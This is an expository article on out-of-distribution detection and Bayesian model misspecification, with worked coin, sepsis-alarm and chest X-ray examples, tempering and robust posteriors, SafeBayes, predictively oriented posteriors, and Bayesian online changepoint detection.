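# Out-of-distribution detection and sudden change in probabilistic models with fixed priors

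## Fixed priors and the ways data can shift

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising data that come from a different distribution than a statistical model's training data. Such data are called out-of-distribution (OOD), while data from the same distribution as the training data are called in-distribution (ID). Statisticians have worked on closely related problems, such as outlier detection, for many decades. The subject is newer in deep learning. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trace the rapid growth in methods to a simple baseline from 2016.

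Out-of-distribution detection is needed because a model returns an answer for any input of the right format. A classifier trained to distinguish pneumonia from heart failure on chest X-rays will also label a knee X-ray as one of the two, and it may assign that label a high probability.

A Bayesian model expresses uncertainty by assigning weights to a list of competing hypotheses, and it learns only by moving weight between them. The list and the starting weights are its prior. The prior is fixed if nobody revises the list once the data arrive. An explanation missing from a fixed prior can never gain weight, however well it would have fitted the data.

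### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose someone wants to forecast the tosses of a coin that may be bent. Each hypothesis is a number θ between 0 and 1, the probability of heads. The likelihood of θ is the probability that θ gives to the tosses actually seen. For three heads and then a tail it is θ³(1 − θ). Bayes' rule multiplies the prior weight of each θ by its likelihood and rescales the result so that the weights again add up to one:

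$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(\theta)\,p(D \mid \theta)}{\int p(\theta')\,p(D \mid \theta')\,d\theta'}$$

Here D is the data, and the new weights p(θ | D) are the posterior. With a uniform prior, which gives every bias equal weight, the denominator is 1/20 and the posterior is 20θ³(1 − θ), which peaks at θ = 0.75.

To forecast the next toss, the model averages θ over the posterior. This average gives the predictive distribution, which for the bent coin assigns heads a probability of 2/3, up from 1/2 before the first toss. The forecast is slightly below the raw frequency of 3/4 because four tosses leave considerable posterior weight on lower values of θ. In general, after h heads in n tosses, the forecast is (h + 1)/(n + 2).

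Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which hypothesis is right, and more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that remains in the data even when the right hypothesis is known. The posterior for θ has a standard deviation of 0.18 after four tosses and 0.014 after 750 heads in 1,000 tosses, but the next toss still has about a one in four chance of coming up tails.

### What the model takes for granted

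That calculation depends on three choices made before the first toss: the uniform weights on θ, the family of distributions (independent tosses, each with the same chance of heads), and the assumption that one unchanging coin produces all the data.

The starting weights usually matter least. A person who expects coins to be fair might begin as though nine heads and nine tails had already come up. After three heads and a tail, this person gives the next toss a 0.54 probability of heads, compared with 0.67 under the uniform prior. After 750 heads in 1,000 tosses, the two forecasts are 0.745 and 0.750. The prior's influence shrinks because it enters the calculation only once, while each toss multiplies in another factor of likelihood. The exception is a prior that puts zero weight on all biases above 0.7. Multiplying zero by a likelihood still gives zero, so those biases keep zero weight however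 many heads come up.

More data reduces the influence of the prior over θ but generally does not correct a wrong model family. For example, a model might treat coin tosses as independent, with probability θ of heads, when the tossing machine actually repeats its last result nine times in ten. Over a long run, the machine produces about as many heads as tails, so the model's forecast settles at 1/2. Straight after a head, however, the true probability of another head is 0.9. A million further tosses will only concentrate the posterior more tightly around θ = 0.5, because no value of θ describes a sequence in which each toss depends on the last. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, calls a model misspecified when no value of its parameter matches the process that generated the data, and draws the same contrast between how more data affects the prior's influence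 and a wrong model. The posterior of a misspecified model still concentrates, typically on the member of the family closest to the true process.

A model that assumes one unchanging process can fail even when its family contains the right distribution at every moment. Suppose a coin with bias 0.8 gives 400 heads in 500 tosses, and someone then swaps it for a coin with bias 0.2. The forecast for heads is 0.80 at the swap, 0.70 after 100 tosses of the new coin with 20 heads, and still 0.50 after 500 tosses. With enough tosses the forecast does approach 0.2, but the number needed grows with the length of the history before the swap. If the two coins keep alternating every 500 tosses, the forecast ends up near 0.5, which is wrong for both. This is strictly a form of misspecification too, since a family with a single constant θ leaves out every sequence in which θ changes. It deserves separate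 treatment because the modeller can fix it by keeping the coins and adding a rule for swapping them.

The epistemic uncertainty of such a model does not reflect either failure, because it measures only disagreement among the hypotheses on the list. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, make this point for neural networks with a probability distribution over their parameters, where the usual Bayesian treatment leaves out uncertainty from model misspecification.

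### Kinds of shift in a hospital

Real data can depart from a model's assumptions in several ways, nearly all of which can occur in a hospital. Let x be the input to a diagnostic classifier (vital signs, laboratory values, an X-ray) and y the correct diagnosis.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of x changes while the relation of x to y stays the same. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on younger patients and then used on older ones. Under concept shift, the relation of x to y changes. When doctors moved from the Sepsis-2 to the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis, the criteria changed from signs of inflammation to signs of failing organs. A patient with an infection, a fever and a fast pulse but no signs of organ failure could therefore lose the label even though their measurements stayed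 the same. Semantic shift introduces classes that were absent in training. COVID-19 had no code in ICD-10, the standard catalogue of diagnoses, until April 2020. Hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress, and a classifier limited to the old labels has no correct label for these patients.

Authors use these terms differently. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), for instance, counts both concept shift and changes in how common each label is as semantic shift. The categories also don't identify the cause of a shift. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital, where the inputs have a different distribution. The staff treat this as covariate shift and reweight the training cases to resemble the new patients, which hardly helps. The two hospitals use different monitors, so the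 same patient produces different readings, and the right fix is to calibrate the monitors. Butler and colleagues add that in healthcare, shifts in several components at once are more common than the pure kinds.

Those terms describe what changes, while a changepoint is a moment when the process changes abruptly, whatever the change consists of. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) tracked a widely used commercial sepsis alarm through the arrival of COVID-19. The alarm went off for 9% of patients a day three weeks before a hospital's first COVID-19 case and 21% three weeks after it. The total number of alerts rose by 43% over that period, although the hospitals held 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained. The weekly figures after the first case were 9, 11, 15, 21 and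 23%, so even this apparently abrupt change took about a month, and calling it a changepoint is a simplification that suits some timescales better than others.

Whether a model can handle a change depends on what its prior contains. A modeller worried about swapped coins can add a hypothesis for every toss at which a swap might happen, with any bias allowed afterwards. The model can then represent the swap from 0.8 to 0.2, and its forecast will recover within a few dozen tosses. But if the replacement is a device that strictly alternates heads and tails, every hypothesis about swaps and biases forecasts 1/2 at best, even though the sequence is perfectly predictable. This is a paradigm shift, meaning a change after which no hypothesis in the fixed prior describes the data well. In the hospital, a model that lists influenza and lets its frequency vary can represent a bad influenza winter. COVID-19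 in early 2020 was a paradigm shift for any model that could explain each patient's illness only by a fixed list of older diseases. The term therefore describes a relation between an event and a prior, so the same event can be a paradigm shift for one model but not for another.

### Unusual inputs, changed sources and wrong predictions

Someone monitoring a deployed model may want to know whether a particular input is unusual, whether the source of the data has changed, or whether the next prediction will be wrong. These are different problems, and a single alarm may not work for all three.

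The swapped coin shows the difference between an unusual observation and a changed source. Heads and tails were both common before the swap, so no single toss after it is unusual, but the source has changed and the forecast is badly off. Only a run of tosses can reveal the swap. The new sepsis definition is even harder to detect. The patients' measurements can keep exactly the same distribution while the correct labels change, so no detector that looks only at the inputs could notice, whether it examines them one at a time or together.

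The opposite case, an unusual input that the model handles correctly, is common in image recognition. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened the photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small images in ten classes, and tested an ordinary neural network on them. Its accuracy was 93.7% on the original images and 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of two, three and four. Suppose 1,000 original images and 1,000 at a factor of two were given to a perfect OOD detector, with the brightened ones counted as OOD. It would reject all the brightened images, including 804 that the network would classify correctly, and accept all the originals, including 63 that the network would get wrong. It is also unclear why a factor of two should count as OOD, and the same problem arises for many changes other than brightness. When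 an input belongs to a new class, the network cannot classify it correctly because it lacks the label, so rejecting the input never discards a correct answer. The network can still make errors on familiar-looking inputs, which the detector would accept.

Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a safety monitor by the errors it catches. Theory supports them at least in that predicting a classifier's mistakes and detecting OOD inputs call for different scores. According to *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024), the best rule for predicting mistakes rejects an input when its most probable class has a low probability. The best rule for OOD detection rejects an input x when the ratio p(x | in)/p(x | out) is small, meaning that x is much more typical of the outside source than of the training source. Computing that ratio requires some assumption about what lies outside.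 Only the first rule should reject an X-ray halfway between two familiar diseases. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, accordingly give each input two scores, each with its own threshold, and accept a prediction only if both scores pass.

Watching the source is still useful in practice because counting errors requires the right answers, which in a hospital may arrive weeks later or cost too much to collect. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil et al., 2024) analysed 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital system, taken before and after COVID-19 appeared. A test that compared recent images and model outputs with earlier ones detected the first wave after some delay, while the classifier's measured performance barely changed. That performance figure was an average over 14 findings, so it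 could have hidden larger changes in some of them. When the researchers artificially altered the mix of hospital sites, scores for single findings changed more than the averages did.

*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) tested alarms on shifts constructed so that their effect on a classifier's outputs was known in advance. The last layer of a typical classifier turns an internal list of numbers h into outputs Wh + b, where W is a matrix. If Wδ = 0, adding δ to h leaves every output unchanged. The researchers shifted the internal numbers of two chest X-ray classifiers in this way. An alarm that monitored the internal numbers fired in all six trials. An alarm on the outputs correctly fired in none, since the outputs had changed by less than one part in a trillion. In a second experiment, with two other networks, the researchers shifted the outputs themselves.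 The larger shifts made the predicted probabilities worse and set off the output alarm every time, but did not set off the internal alarm. These shifts are artificial, and the first two classifiers fell short of the quality minimum that the study had set in advance (the other two met theirs). However, the algebra alone is enough to show that an alarm can correctly detect a change that has no effect on the predictions.

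### Measuring a detector

Most detectors give each input a score, higher for more unusual, and leave the user to choose a threshold. Two numbers dominate the literature. AUROC is the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, so 0.5 amounts to guessing and 1 to perfect separation. FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that slip through as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. (The "false positives" of its name are accepted outsiders, because the convention treats ID as the positive class.)

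Suppose a detector scores 20 familiar X-rays and 5 unfamiliar ones, which makes 100 pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image. Three of the unfamiliar images score above all 20 familiar ones, one scores above 14 of them and one above 6. The unfamiliar image has the higher score in 60 + 14 + 6 = 80 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.80. A threshold that accepts 19 of the 20 familiar images also accepts two of the five unfamiliar ones, so the FPR@95 is 40%. Now suppose instead that every unfamiliar image scores above exactly 16 familiar images and below the other four. The AUROC is again 0.80, but a threshold that accepts 19 familiar images now accepts all five unfamiliar ones, so the FPR@95 is 100% and the detector is useless at the setting a hospital would choose.

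Neither number reflects how rare out-of-distribution images are. If 100 images in 100,000 are out-of-distribution, the better of these two detectors catches 60 of them and raises 4,995 false alarms, so a radiologist checking the alarms looks at about 83 ordinary X-rays for every out-of-distribution image.

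## Why more data can make a wrong model more certain

A misspecified model usually becomes more certain as it gets more data, even when none of its hypotheses fit, because Bayes' rule compares the listed hypotheses only with one another. This is one reason a hospital needs separate alarms to detect when its models' hypotheses have stopped fitting.

### Zero weight and missing hypotheses

No evidence can raise a prior weight of zero, so the statistician Dennis Lindley advised giving at least a little weight to everything that is not logically impossible. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's 1650 letter begging the leaders of the Church of Scotland to think it possible that they might be mistaken.

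Suppose a model allows a coin only two biases, 0.3 and 0.6, with equal prior weights, and the coin is in fact fair. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the likelihood of 0.6 divided by that of 0.3 is

$$\frac{0.6^{50}\times 0.4^{50}}{0.3^{50}\times 0.7^{50}} = \left(\frac{0.24}{0.21}\right)^{50} \approx 790.$$

The posterior weight on 0.6 is therefore 99.9%, although both hypotheses are false. Another 100 tosses with 50 heads raise the odds to about 630,000 to 1. If the modeller had followed Cromwell's rule and given a fair coin a prior weight of one in a million, that hypothesis would have overtaken 0.6 after about 640 tosses, half of them heads. But the rule only helps with hypotheses the modeller thought to include, and adding new ones later is a separate problem.

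A wrong model can also become certain of one hypothesis when all its hypotheses are equally wrong. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) considers a fair coin and two equally wrong hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.2 or that it is 0.8. Each head in excess of the number of tails multiplies the odds for 0.8 by four. With 55 heads in 100 tosses the excess is ten, so the odds are about a million to one. A fair coin produces a lead of at least ten, for heads or for tails, in about 37% of runs of 100 tosses, and in those runs the posterior favours one hypothesis by at least a million to one purely by chance.

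### The pseudo-true parameter

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how wrong a hypothesis is in the sense that matters to Bayes' rule. For a true density g and a hypothesis with density p_θ, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,p_\theta) = \int g(x)\,\log\frac{g(x)}{p_\theta(x)}\,dx.$$

This is the average amount, per observation, by which the log-likelihood of the true distribution exceeds that of θ. It is zero only if the two distributions coincide. For the fair coin, the divergence is 0.020 when θ is a bias of 0.6 and 0.087 when θ is a bias of 0.3. Over 100 tosses, the difference of 0.067 per toss adds up to the logarithm of the 790-to-1 odds. Because such differences accumulate, the odds between two hypotheses typically grow exponentially with the amount of data, even if neither is close to the truth.

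The value of θ with the smallest divergence is the pseudo-true parameter, θ*. Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, under technical conditions, the posterior of a misspecified model gathers around θ*, or around the set of best values if several tie. Bas Kleijn and Aad van der Vaart worked out its shape in 2012. Jewson reviews both results. For n independent observations and a sufficiently smooth model, the posterior approaches a normal distribution around the maximum likelihood estimate, the value θ̂ that gives the data the highest likelihood:

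$$\theta \mid D \;\approx\; N\!\left(\hat\theta,\ \tfrac{1}{n}V^{-1}\right), \qquad V = -\,\mathbb{E}_g\!\left[\nabla^2_\theta \log p_{\theta^*}(X)\right].$$

The estimate θ̂ itself varies from one sample to the next, with a different variance:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) \;\approx\; \tfrac{1}{n}\,V^{-1} J\,V^{-1}, \qquad J = \operatorname{Var}_g\!\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_{\theta^*}(X)\right].$$

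Here V is the curvature of the average log-likelihood at its peak, and J is the variance of its slope across single observations. Statisticians call the second formula the sandwich variance because J stands between two copies of V⁻¹. In a correct model, J equals V, so the two variances agree and, by the ordinary Bernstein-von Mises theorem, a 95% posterior interval covers the true parameter in about 95% of large samples. In a misspecified model, J and V generally differ, but the width of the posterior still depends only on V. Bochkina (2022) points out in *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* that the posterior variance then no longer matches the smallest variance an unbiased estimator could have.

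### Data with two peaks

An example shows how this affects an interval and a forecast. The model treats every observation as normal with unknown mean μ and variance 1, and the prior on μ is flat. In reality, half the observations come from a normal distribution with mean −3 and half from one with mean 3, each with variance 1.

The data as a whole have mean 0 and variance 10. The divergence from the truth to a normal with mean μ is about 3.8 + μ²/2, which is smallest at μ = 0, so the pseudo-true mean is 0. The 3.8 measures how badly the whole family fits, but it is the same for every μ, so it cancels when Bayes' rule compares one μ with another. The posterior is N(x̄, 1/n), where x̄ is the sample mean. It is exactly as narrow as it would be if a single normal had produced the data.

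In the formulas above, V = 1 and J = 10, so the posterior variance is 1/n and the sandwich variance is 10/n. After 1,000 observations the posterior standard deviation is 0.032, but the sample mean varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of 0.1. The 95% interval therefore extends only 0.62 standard deviations of the sample mean to either side, and it covers the pseudo-true mean about 46% of the time. A larger sample shrinks the interval and the variation of the mean in the same proportion, so the coverage stays at 46%. If the data came instead from a single normal with a variance below 1, the interval would be too wide.

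The forecast for the next observation is worse than the interval. It peaks near 0, where its density is 0.40 and the true density is 0.0044. Its central 95% range contains only about 15% of new observations. A plot of the data would show the mismatch at once, and predictive checks detect it more systematically, but neither is part of Bayes' rule.

Zero is the correct population average, so an analyst who needs only the average has the right target, but the interval is too short. The forecast is useless for predicting where the next observation will fall.

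More data can also make a wrong regression model more certain. *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (White, Bandy and Portone, 2025) fits a straight line to noisy measurements of a sine curve, using the correct noise level. As the number of measurements rises from 15 to 50 and then 250, the band of plausible lines narrows, even though no straight line can follow the curve.

### Tempering and robust losses

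One remedy is to make the data count for less. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power w, usually between 0 and 1:

$$p_w(\theta \mid D) \;\propto\; p(\theta)\,p(D \mid \theta)^{w}.$$

With w = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with w = 0 the posterior equals the prior. In the two-peaked example, the tempered posterior is N(x̄, 1/(wn)). Setting w = 0.1 makes its variance equal to the sandwich variance of 10/n, and the 95% interval again covers the pseudo-true mean 95% of the time. After 1,000 observations, however, the forecast variance has only risen from 1.001 to 1.01, and the forecast still has a single peak at 0. Tempering corrects the uncertainty about μ, but that was only a small part of what was wrong with the forecast.

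A single w cannot correct every interval when a model has several parameters. If the model assumes a noise variance of 1 for two instruments whose true variances are 10 and 1, the mean of the first needs w = 0.1 and the mean of the second needs w = 1. Jewson describes methods that avoid this by reshaping the log-likelihood or replacing it with a quadratic expression, so that the posterior has the full sandwich variance. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Lee, Liu and Nicholls, 2025) surveys methods including BayesBag, which needs no w. BayesBag resamples the data many times with replacement, computes a posterior for each resampled dataset, and averages the posteriors. In the two-peaked example, this gives a variance of about 11/n and coverage of about 96%.

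Robust losses change the target itself. They start from the fact that the ordinary posterior is also the solution of an optimisation problem. Among all distributions q over θ, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[-\log p(D \mid \theta)\right] + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p),$$

where the first term penalises a poor fit to the data and the second penalises distance from the prior p. Nothing in this problem requires the model to be true. Jewson therefore regards the posterior of a misspecified model as still valid for anyone who accepts these two penalties as the right ones. It also becomes possible to put another loss ℓ(D, θ) in place of the negative log-likelihood. The solution is then proportional to p(θ) exp(−ℓ(D, θ)), which statisticians call a Gibbs posterior.

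The usual reason for replacing the log-likelihood with another loss is outliers. The negative log-likelihood goes to infinity as the density of an observation goes to zero, so a few extreme values can have a large influence on the fit. Suppose 95% of the data come from a normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other 5% come from a faulty instrument that reads about 20. The pseudo-true mean is then about 1, which is one standard deviation from the centre of the good data. Lee and colleagues use a family of losses with a parameter β, where β = 1 gives the log-likelihood. For a normal with known variance, setting β = 2 means choosing the μ that maximises the sum of the densities p(xᵢ | μ). A reading of 20 adds almost nothing to that sum when μ is near 0, so the best-fitting μ moves back to 0.

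In the two-peaked example, this loss has two equally good targets, close to −3 and 3. In a finite sample, the Gibbs posterior usually favours whichever side happens to have more observations. If 516 of 1,000 observations lie on the right, it will typically favour 3 by about 8,000 to 1. The forecast now has a peak in a sensible place, but it treats nearly half the data as outliers. The odds also depend on the scale of the loss, which is arbitrary. Doubling the loss squares the odds without changing the targets, so a Gibbs posterior also needs a w.

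### Choosing w

Jewson lists several ways to choose w. One is to set it so that the intervals have the right coverage under repeated sampling. Another is to match the posterior to a Bayesian form of the bootstrap, which measures how much an estimate changes when the observations get random weights. A third is to match the amount of information that the experiment should supply. According to Lee and colleagues, nothing justifies giving w a prior and learning it from the same data as the other unknowns, so they learn it from held-out data.

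The method has two versions. The first is designed to give a posterior with high density at the pseudo-true parameter, and the second to give good forecasts of single new observations. In the two-peaked example with 1,000 observations, the best weight for the first version is w = 0.1 on average. The best weight for the second is w ≈ 0.0001, which makes the whole sample count for about a ninth of one observation. The posterior for μ is then so wide that the forecast becomes a normal with variance 10. This forecast has the right overall spread but still peaks at 0, where there are hardly any data.

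This extreme value of w also explains why tempering improves forecasts so little in large samples. Lee and colleagues recount a proof by McLatchie and others that the forecast of a tempered posterior approaches that of the single best-fitting parameter as the sample grows, provided w stays bounded. In the example, the w that gives the best forecasts shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Lee and colleagues reply that their method is meant for a fixed training sample, often small relative to the number of parameters. White and colleagues object more broadly that tempered and Gibbs posteriors still contract as data accumulate, so they can still give poor forecasts.

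### A regression that fits noise

In the cases so far, the posterior has converged to the pseudo-true parameter, but this can take a very long time. *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) notes that Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorem assumes the posterior concentrates there at a suitable rate. Kleijn and van der Vaart give separate conditions under which independent data satisfy this assumption. Grünwald and van Ommen simulated a regression in which standard methods went badly wrong even though the model contained the right answer.

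A fair coin toss decided whether each data point was "easy", meaning that all its inputs and its output were exactly 0. If it was not easy, its inputs were independent standard normal numbers, and its output was 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus normal noise with variance 1/20. The candidate models were linear regressions on the first p inputs, with p from 0 to 50 in one experiment and from 0 to 100 in another. All of them wrongly assumed the same noise variance at every point, but the model with four inputs could otherwise be exactly right. Its best version had the true coefficients and a noise variance of 1/40, the average of 0 and 1/20.

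Standard Bayesian averaging over these models performed badly. For samples of up to about 100 points, its expected squared error, averaged over all sample sizes up to that point, was about three times that of the best model. The posterior favoured models with too many inputs, and its predicted errors were too small. Performance recovered in large samples, but later with 100 candidate inputs than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect, but did not prove, that it would never recover with unlimited inputs. In a control experiment without easy points and with noise variance 1/40 throughout, standard Bayes performed very well, and the extra inputs made no visible difference.

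Part of the reason is probably that the easy points favour models with a small noise variance. A regression that correctly predicts 0 there gets a higher likelihood the smaller its assumed noise. With many inputs, it can also fit the random noise in the other points, which makes a small variance look plausible. Grünwald and van Ommen give a more general explanation. The posterior stayed spread over many regressions, and their average gave the data a higher probability than the best single regression did. In the journal version, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) call this hypercompression and note that it arose without any outliers. The averaged forecasts were therefore good by the logarithmic score, the negative log of the probability given to what happened. Theory guarantees this even for a misspecified model. In this experiment, the total score can exceed the best model's by only about 3 log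 n plus a constant. But a good logarithmic score implies a good squared error only for a single regression, not for an average of several.

Their remedy, SafeBayes, is a way to choose w. For each candidate w it goes through the data in order. At every step it computes the tempered posterior from the earlier points and then the expected loss on the next point if a single θ were drawn at random from that posterior:

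$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p_w(\theta \mid D_{i-1})}\!\left[-\log p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)\right].$$

The usual Bayesian score averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm. It nearly equals the SafeBayes score if the posterior has concentrated. Otherwise the SafeBayes score is higher, and choosing w to minimise it penalises a posterior that predicts well only by mixing regressions that predict badly individually.

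Grünwald and van Ommen tried values of w from 1 down to 1/256. SafeBayes chose values below 1 and needed about twice as many points to reach a given error as in the control experiment, as expected when half the points carry almost no information. In this comparison, it did slightly worse than standard Bayes when the model was correct. Choosing w by the usual Bayesian score or by cross-validation with a logarithmic score failed.

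The case for SafeBayes is narrower than these results might suggest. Grünwald and van Ommen call their design "evilly chosen" and say that whether real data behave this way needs further study. One standard prior from the regression literature also worked well until they increased the share of easy points. In the supplement to the journal version, they acknowledge that SafeBayes cannot handle some misspecification problems. The two-peaked example is one such problem if the aim is correct coverage. With a flat prior, the posterior mean is the sample mean for any w, and a smaller w only adds spread, which raises the expected loss. SafeBayes would therefore choose w = 1 and leave the coverage at 46%.

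### Scoring the forecast directly

McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, take the opposite approach to SafeBayes and make the averaged forecast the target. The ordinary posterior minimises the first of these expressions over all distributions Q on θ, and theirs, in its simplest form, minimises the second:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\int -\log p_\theta(x_i)\,dQ(\theta) + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\Pi)}{n}$$

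$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log \int p_\theta(x_i)\,dQ(\theta) + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\Pi)}{n}$$

Π is the prior, and its influence fades in both expressions as n grows. The expressions differ only in the order of the logarithm and the average. In the first, each hypothesis has to explain all the data alone, while in the second, different hypotheses can explain different parts of the data.

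In the two-peaked example, putting all the weight on μ = 0 gives an average loss of 5.92 per observation under either expression, leaving out the prior term. Splitting the weight evenly between −3 and 3 gives a loss of 10.42 under the first expression, because each hypothesis fits half the data very badly. Under the second, the loss is 2.11, because the averaged forecast is exactly the true distribution. The ordinary posterior therefore concentrates on 0, while the predictively oriented posterior approaches an even split between −3 and 3.

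McLatchie and colleagues prove that, with enough independent data and under regularity conditions, the new forecasts are strictly better in expectation than those of the corresponding Gibbs posterior whenever some average of hypotheses predicts better than any single hypothesis. If the model is correct, the difference between the two sets of forecasts shrinks roughly as log(n)/√n. The new forecasts converge to the truth only if some average of hypotheses reproduces it exactly. If the two clusters in the example had variance 0.25, no average could reproduce them, because averaging normal distributions of variance 1 never makes a narrower peak. The calibration guarantees would not apply in that case either.

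McLatchie and colleagues also applied the method to real data. They used a standard model that predicts whether a putt succeeds from its distance to the hole, with data on 5,988 putts by professional golfers. The ordinary posterior concentrated around one value for the effect of distance, while the new one had two peaks. They suggest that there may be two groups of golfers, though other explanations are possible. In a larger test, they predicted the redshifts of about 78,000 galaxies and quasars from their colours and brightness. The ordinary forecast intervals were too narrow at stated levels above 90%, and the new ones had much better coverage.

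A weight of one half on μ = 3 now means that this hypothesis describes half the data best, not that there is a 50% chance that the mean is 3, as it would under Bayes' rule. More data will not reduce this weight, so it does not represent epistemic uncertainty in the usual sense. An analyst could get a similar forecast by giving the model two peaks to begin with, but as McLatchie and colleagues note, that requires priors on the number of components and their weights, and it changes what the parameters mean.

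Whether the new target is better than SafeBayes depends on the task. Grünwald and van Ommen want a single regression with a low squared error, and an average with an excellent logarithmic score can be misleading for that purpose. McLatchie and colleagues want the whole forecast distribution to match the data. Jewson notes that a better model would remove many of these difficulties, but that even very complex models can be misspecified.

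The predictively oriented posterior is hard to compute in practice because it has no simple formula and cannot be updated from the previous answer when a new observation arrives. McLatchie and colleagues approximate it with a large set of interacting samples, which is slow, needs careful tuning and becomes infeasible in high dimensions if done naively. *Markov chain Monte Carlo for predictively oriented posteriors* (2026) derives an approximation whose density can be calculated at any given point. White and colleagues used a simpler approximation for a simulated contaminant spreading through porous ground, and obtained better estimates of forecast uncertainty than with standard inference. The theory still assumes independent observations, which rules out most data streams. *Predictively-Oriented Kalman Filtering* (2026) extends the approach to the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking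 a hidden quantity that changes over time.

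## Tracking sudden and gradual changes in a data stream

Most remedies for misspecification described so far assume that one process produced all the data. A model that doesn't allow for change adapts slowly when the process changes partway through, as the swapped-coin example showed.

Suppose a sensor reports an unknown mean μ plus normal noise with variance 1, and the prior on μ is flat. The posterior mean is then the average of all readings so far. After 1,000 readings around 0, the true mean jumps to 5. After 100 more readings, the average is only about 500/1,100, or 0.45, and the posterior standard deviation is 0.030, so the true mean is about 150 posterior standard deviations from the estimate. The average covers half the jump after 1,000 readings at the new level and nine tenths of it after 9,000.

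The nth reading moves the estimate by 1/n of the distance between them, and the posterior variance is also 1/n. Neither the fraction nor the variance depends on how badly the new readings fit. Nassar, Brennan and colleagues (2022) prove in *BAM* that more data never increase the posterior variance for a normal mean or a simple linear regression, both with known noise. They also argue that the variance falls on average for any model, regardless of where the data come from, but that average is over the model's own forecasts, and data that contradict the forecasts can raise the variance. For the swapped coin, the posterior standard deviation rises from 0.0179 to 0.0187 over the first 100 tosses after the swap, which is still far too small to reflect a forecast that is wrong by 0.5.

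### Forgetting old readings

One solution is to discount each reading as it ages. With a discount δ per step, a reading from k steps ago enters the posterior with its likelihood raised to the power δᵏ:

$$p(\mu \mid x_{1:t}) \;\propto\; p(\mu)\prod_{j=1}^{t} p(x_j \mid \mu)^{\delta^{\,t-j}}.$$

This is a tempered posterior with a different power for each reading. With δ = 0.95 the powers add up to 20, so the posterior is as wide as one based on 20 readings. After m steps at the new level, the estimate has moved by a fraction 1 − 0.95ᵐ of the jump, so it gets halfway in about 14 steps instead of 1,000.

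Discounting also makes the estimate noisier when nothing changes. Its sampling error in a quiet period is √((1 − δ)/(1 + δ)), or about 0.16 for δ = 0.95, compared with 0.03 for the average of 1,000 readings. With δ = 0.8, the estimate covers half the jump in three to four steps, but the error rises to 0.33. The posterior standard deviation does not help distinguish a quiet period from a jump, because with δ = 0.95 it stays at 0.22 throughout. That is somewhat too wide in a quiet period and far too narrow fourteen steps after the jump, when the estimate is still off by 2.4.

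Another way to forget is to add a little variance to the posterior before each new reading, as a Kalman filter does for a mean that follows a random walk. In this example, adding 0.0026 at each step eventually gives the same updates as a discount of 0.95. The discount therefore suits a mean that moves in random steps of about 0.05, and a jump of 5 is nearly a hundred times that size. Forgetting works much better for slow changes. If the mean rises by 0.01 per step, the discounted estimate lags by about 0.19, while the plain average of 1,000 readings is off by 5.

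### Bayesian online changepoint detection

A model can adapt faster to jumps if it treats them as a separate kind of event. In *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, Adams and MacKay (2007) assume that the stream consists of segments, each with its own parameter drawn independently from the same prior. The first t readings have 2^(t−1) possible patterns of changepoints, but the algorithm only has to track when the current segment began, because earlier segments carry no information about the current one. It does this using the run length r, here the number of readings in the current segment, including the latest.

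The hazard rate h is the prior probability that a new segment starts at the next reading. A constant hazard of 1/250 means that segments last 250 readings on average. Let wₜ(r) be the weight on run length r after reading t, and fᵣ the forecast based only on the last r readings. With no readings to go on, f₀ is the forecast from the prior. When xₜ arrives, each run either grows or ends:

$$w_t(r+1) \;\propto\; (1-h)\,w_{t-1}(r)\,f_r(x_t), \qquad w_t(1) \;\propto\; h\,f_0(x_t)\sum_r w_{t-1}(r).$$

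The algorithm rescales these weights so that they add up to one, and updates the parameter estimate for each run. The next forecast averages over run lengths and allows for another change:

$$p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t}) = \sum_r w_t(r)\left[(1-h)\,f_r(x_{t+1}) + h\,f_0(x_{t+1})\right].$$

Suppose h = 1/250 and a long run of readings around 0 gives the forecast N(0, 1). The prior for a new segment's mean is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, so the forecast for its first reading is N(0, 101). If the next reading is 5, its density is 0.0000015 under the old run and 0.035 under a new segment, a ratio of about 23,600. The prior odds of a change are 1 to 249, so the posterior odds are about 95 to 1 in favour of a change. The mean of the next forecast jumps to about 4.9. The same reading would move the discounted estimate to 0.25 and the plain average to 0.005.

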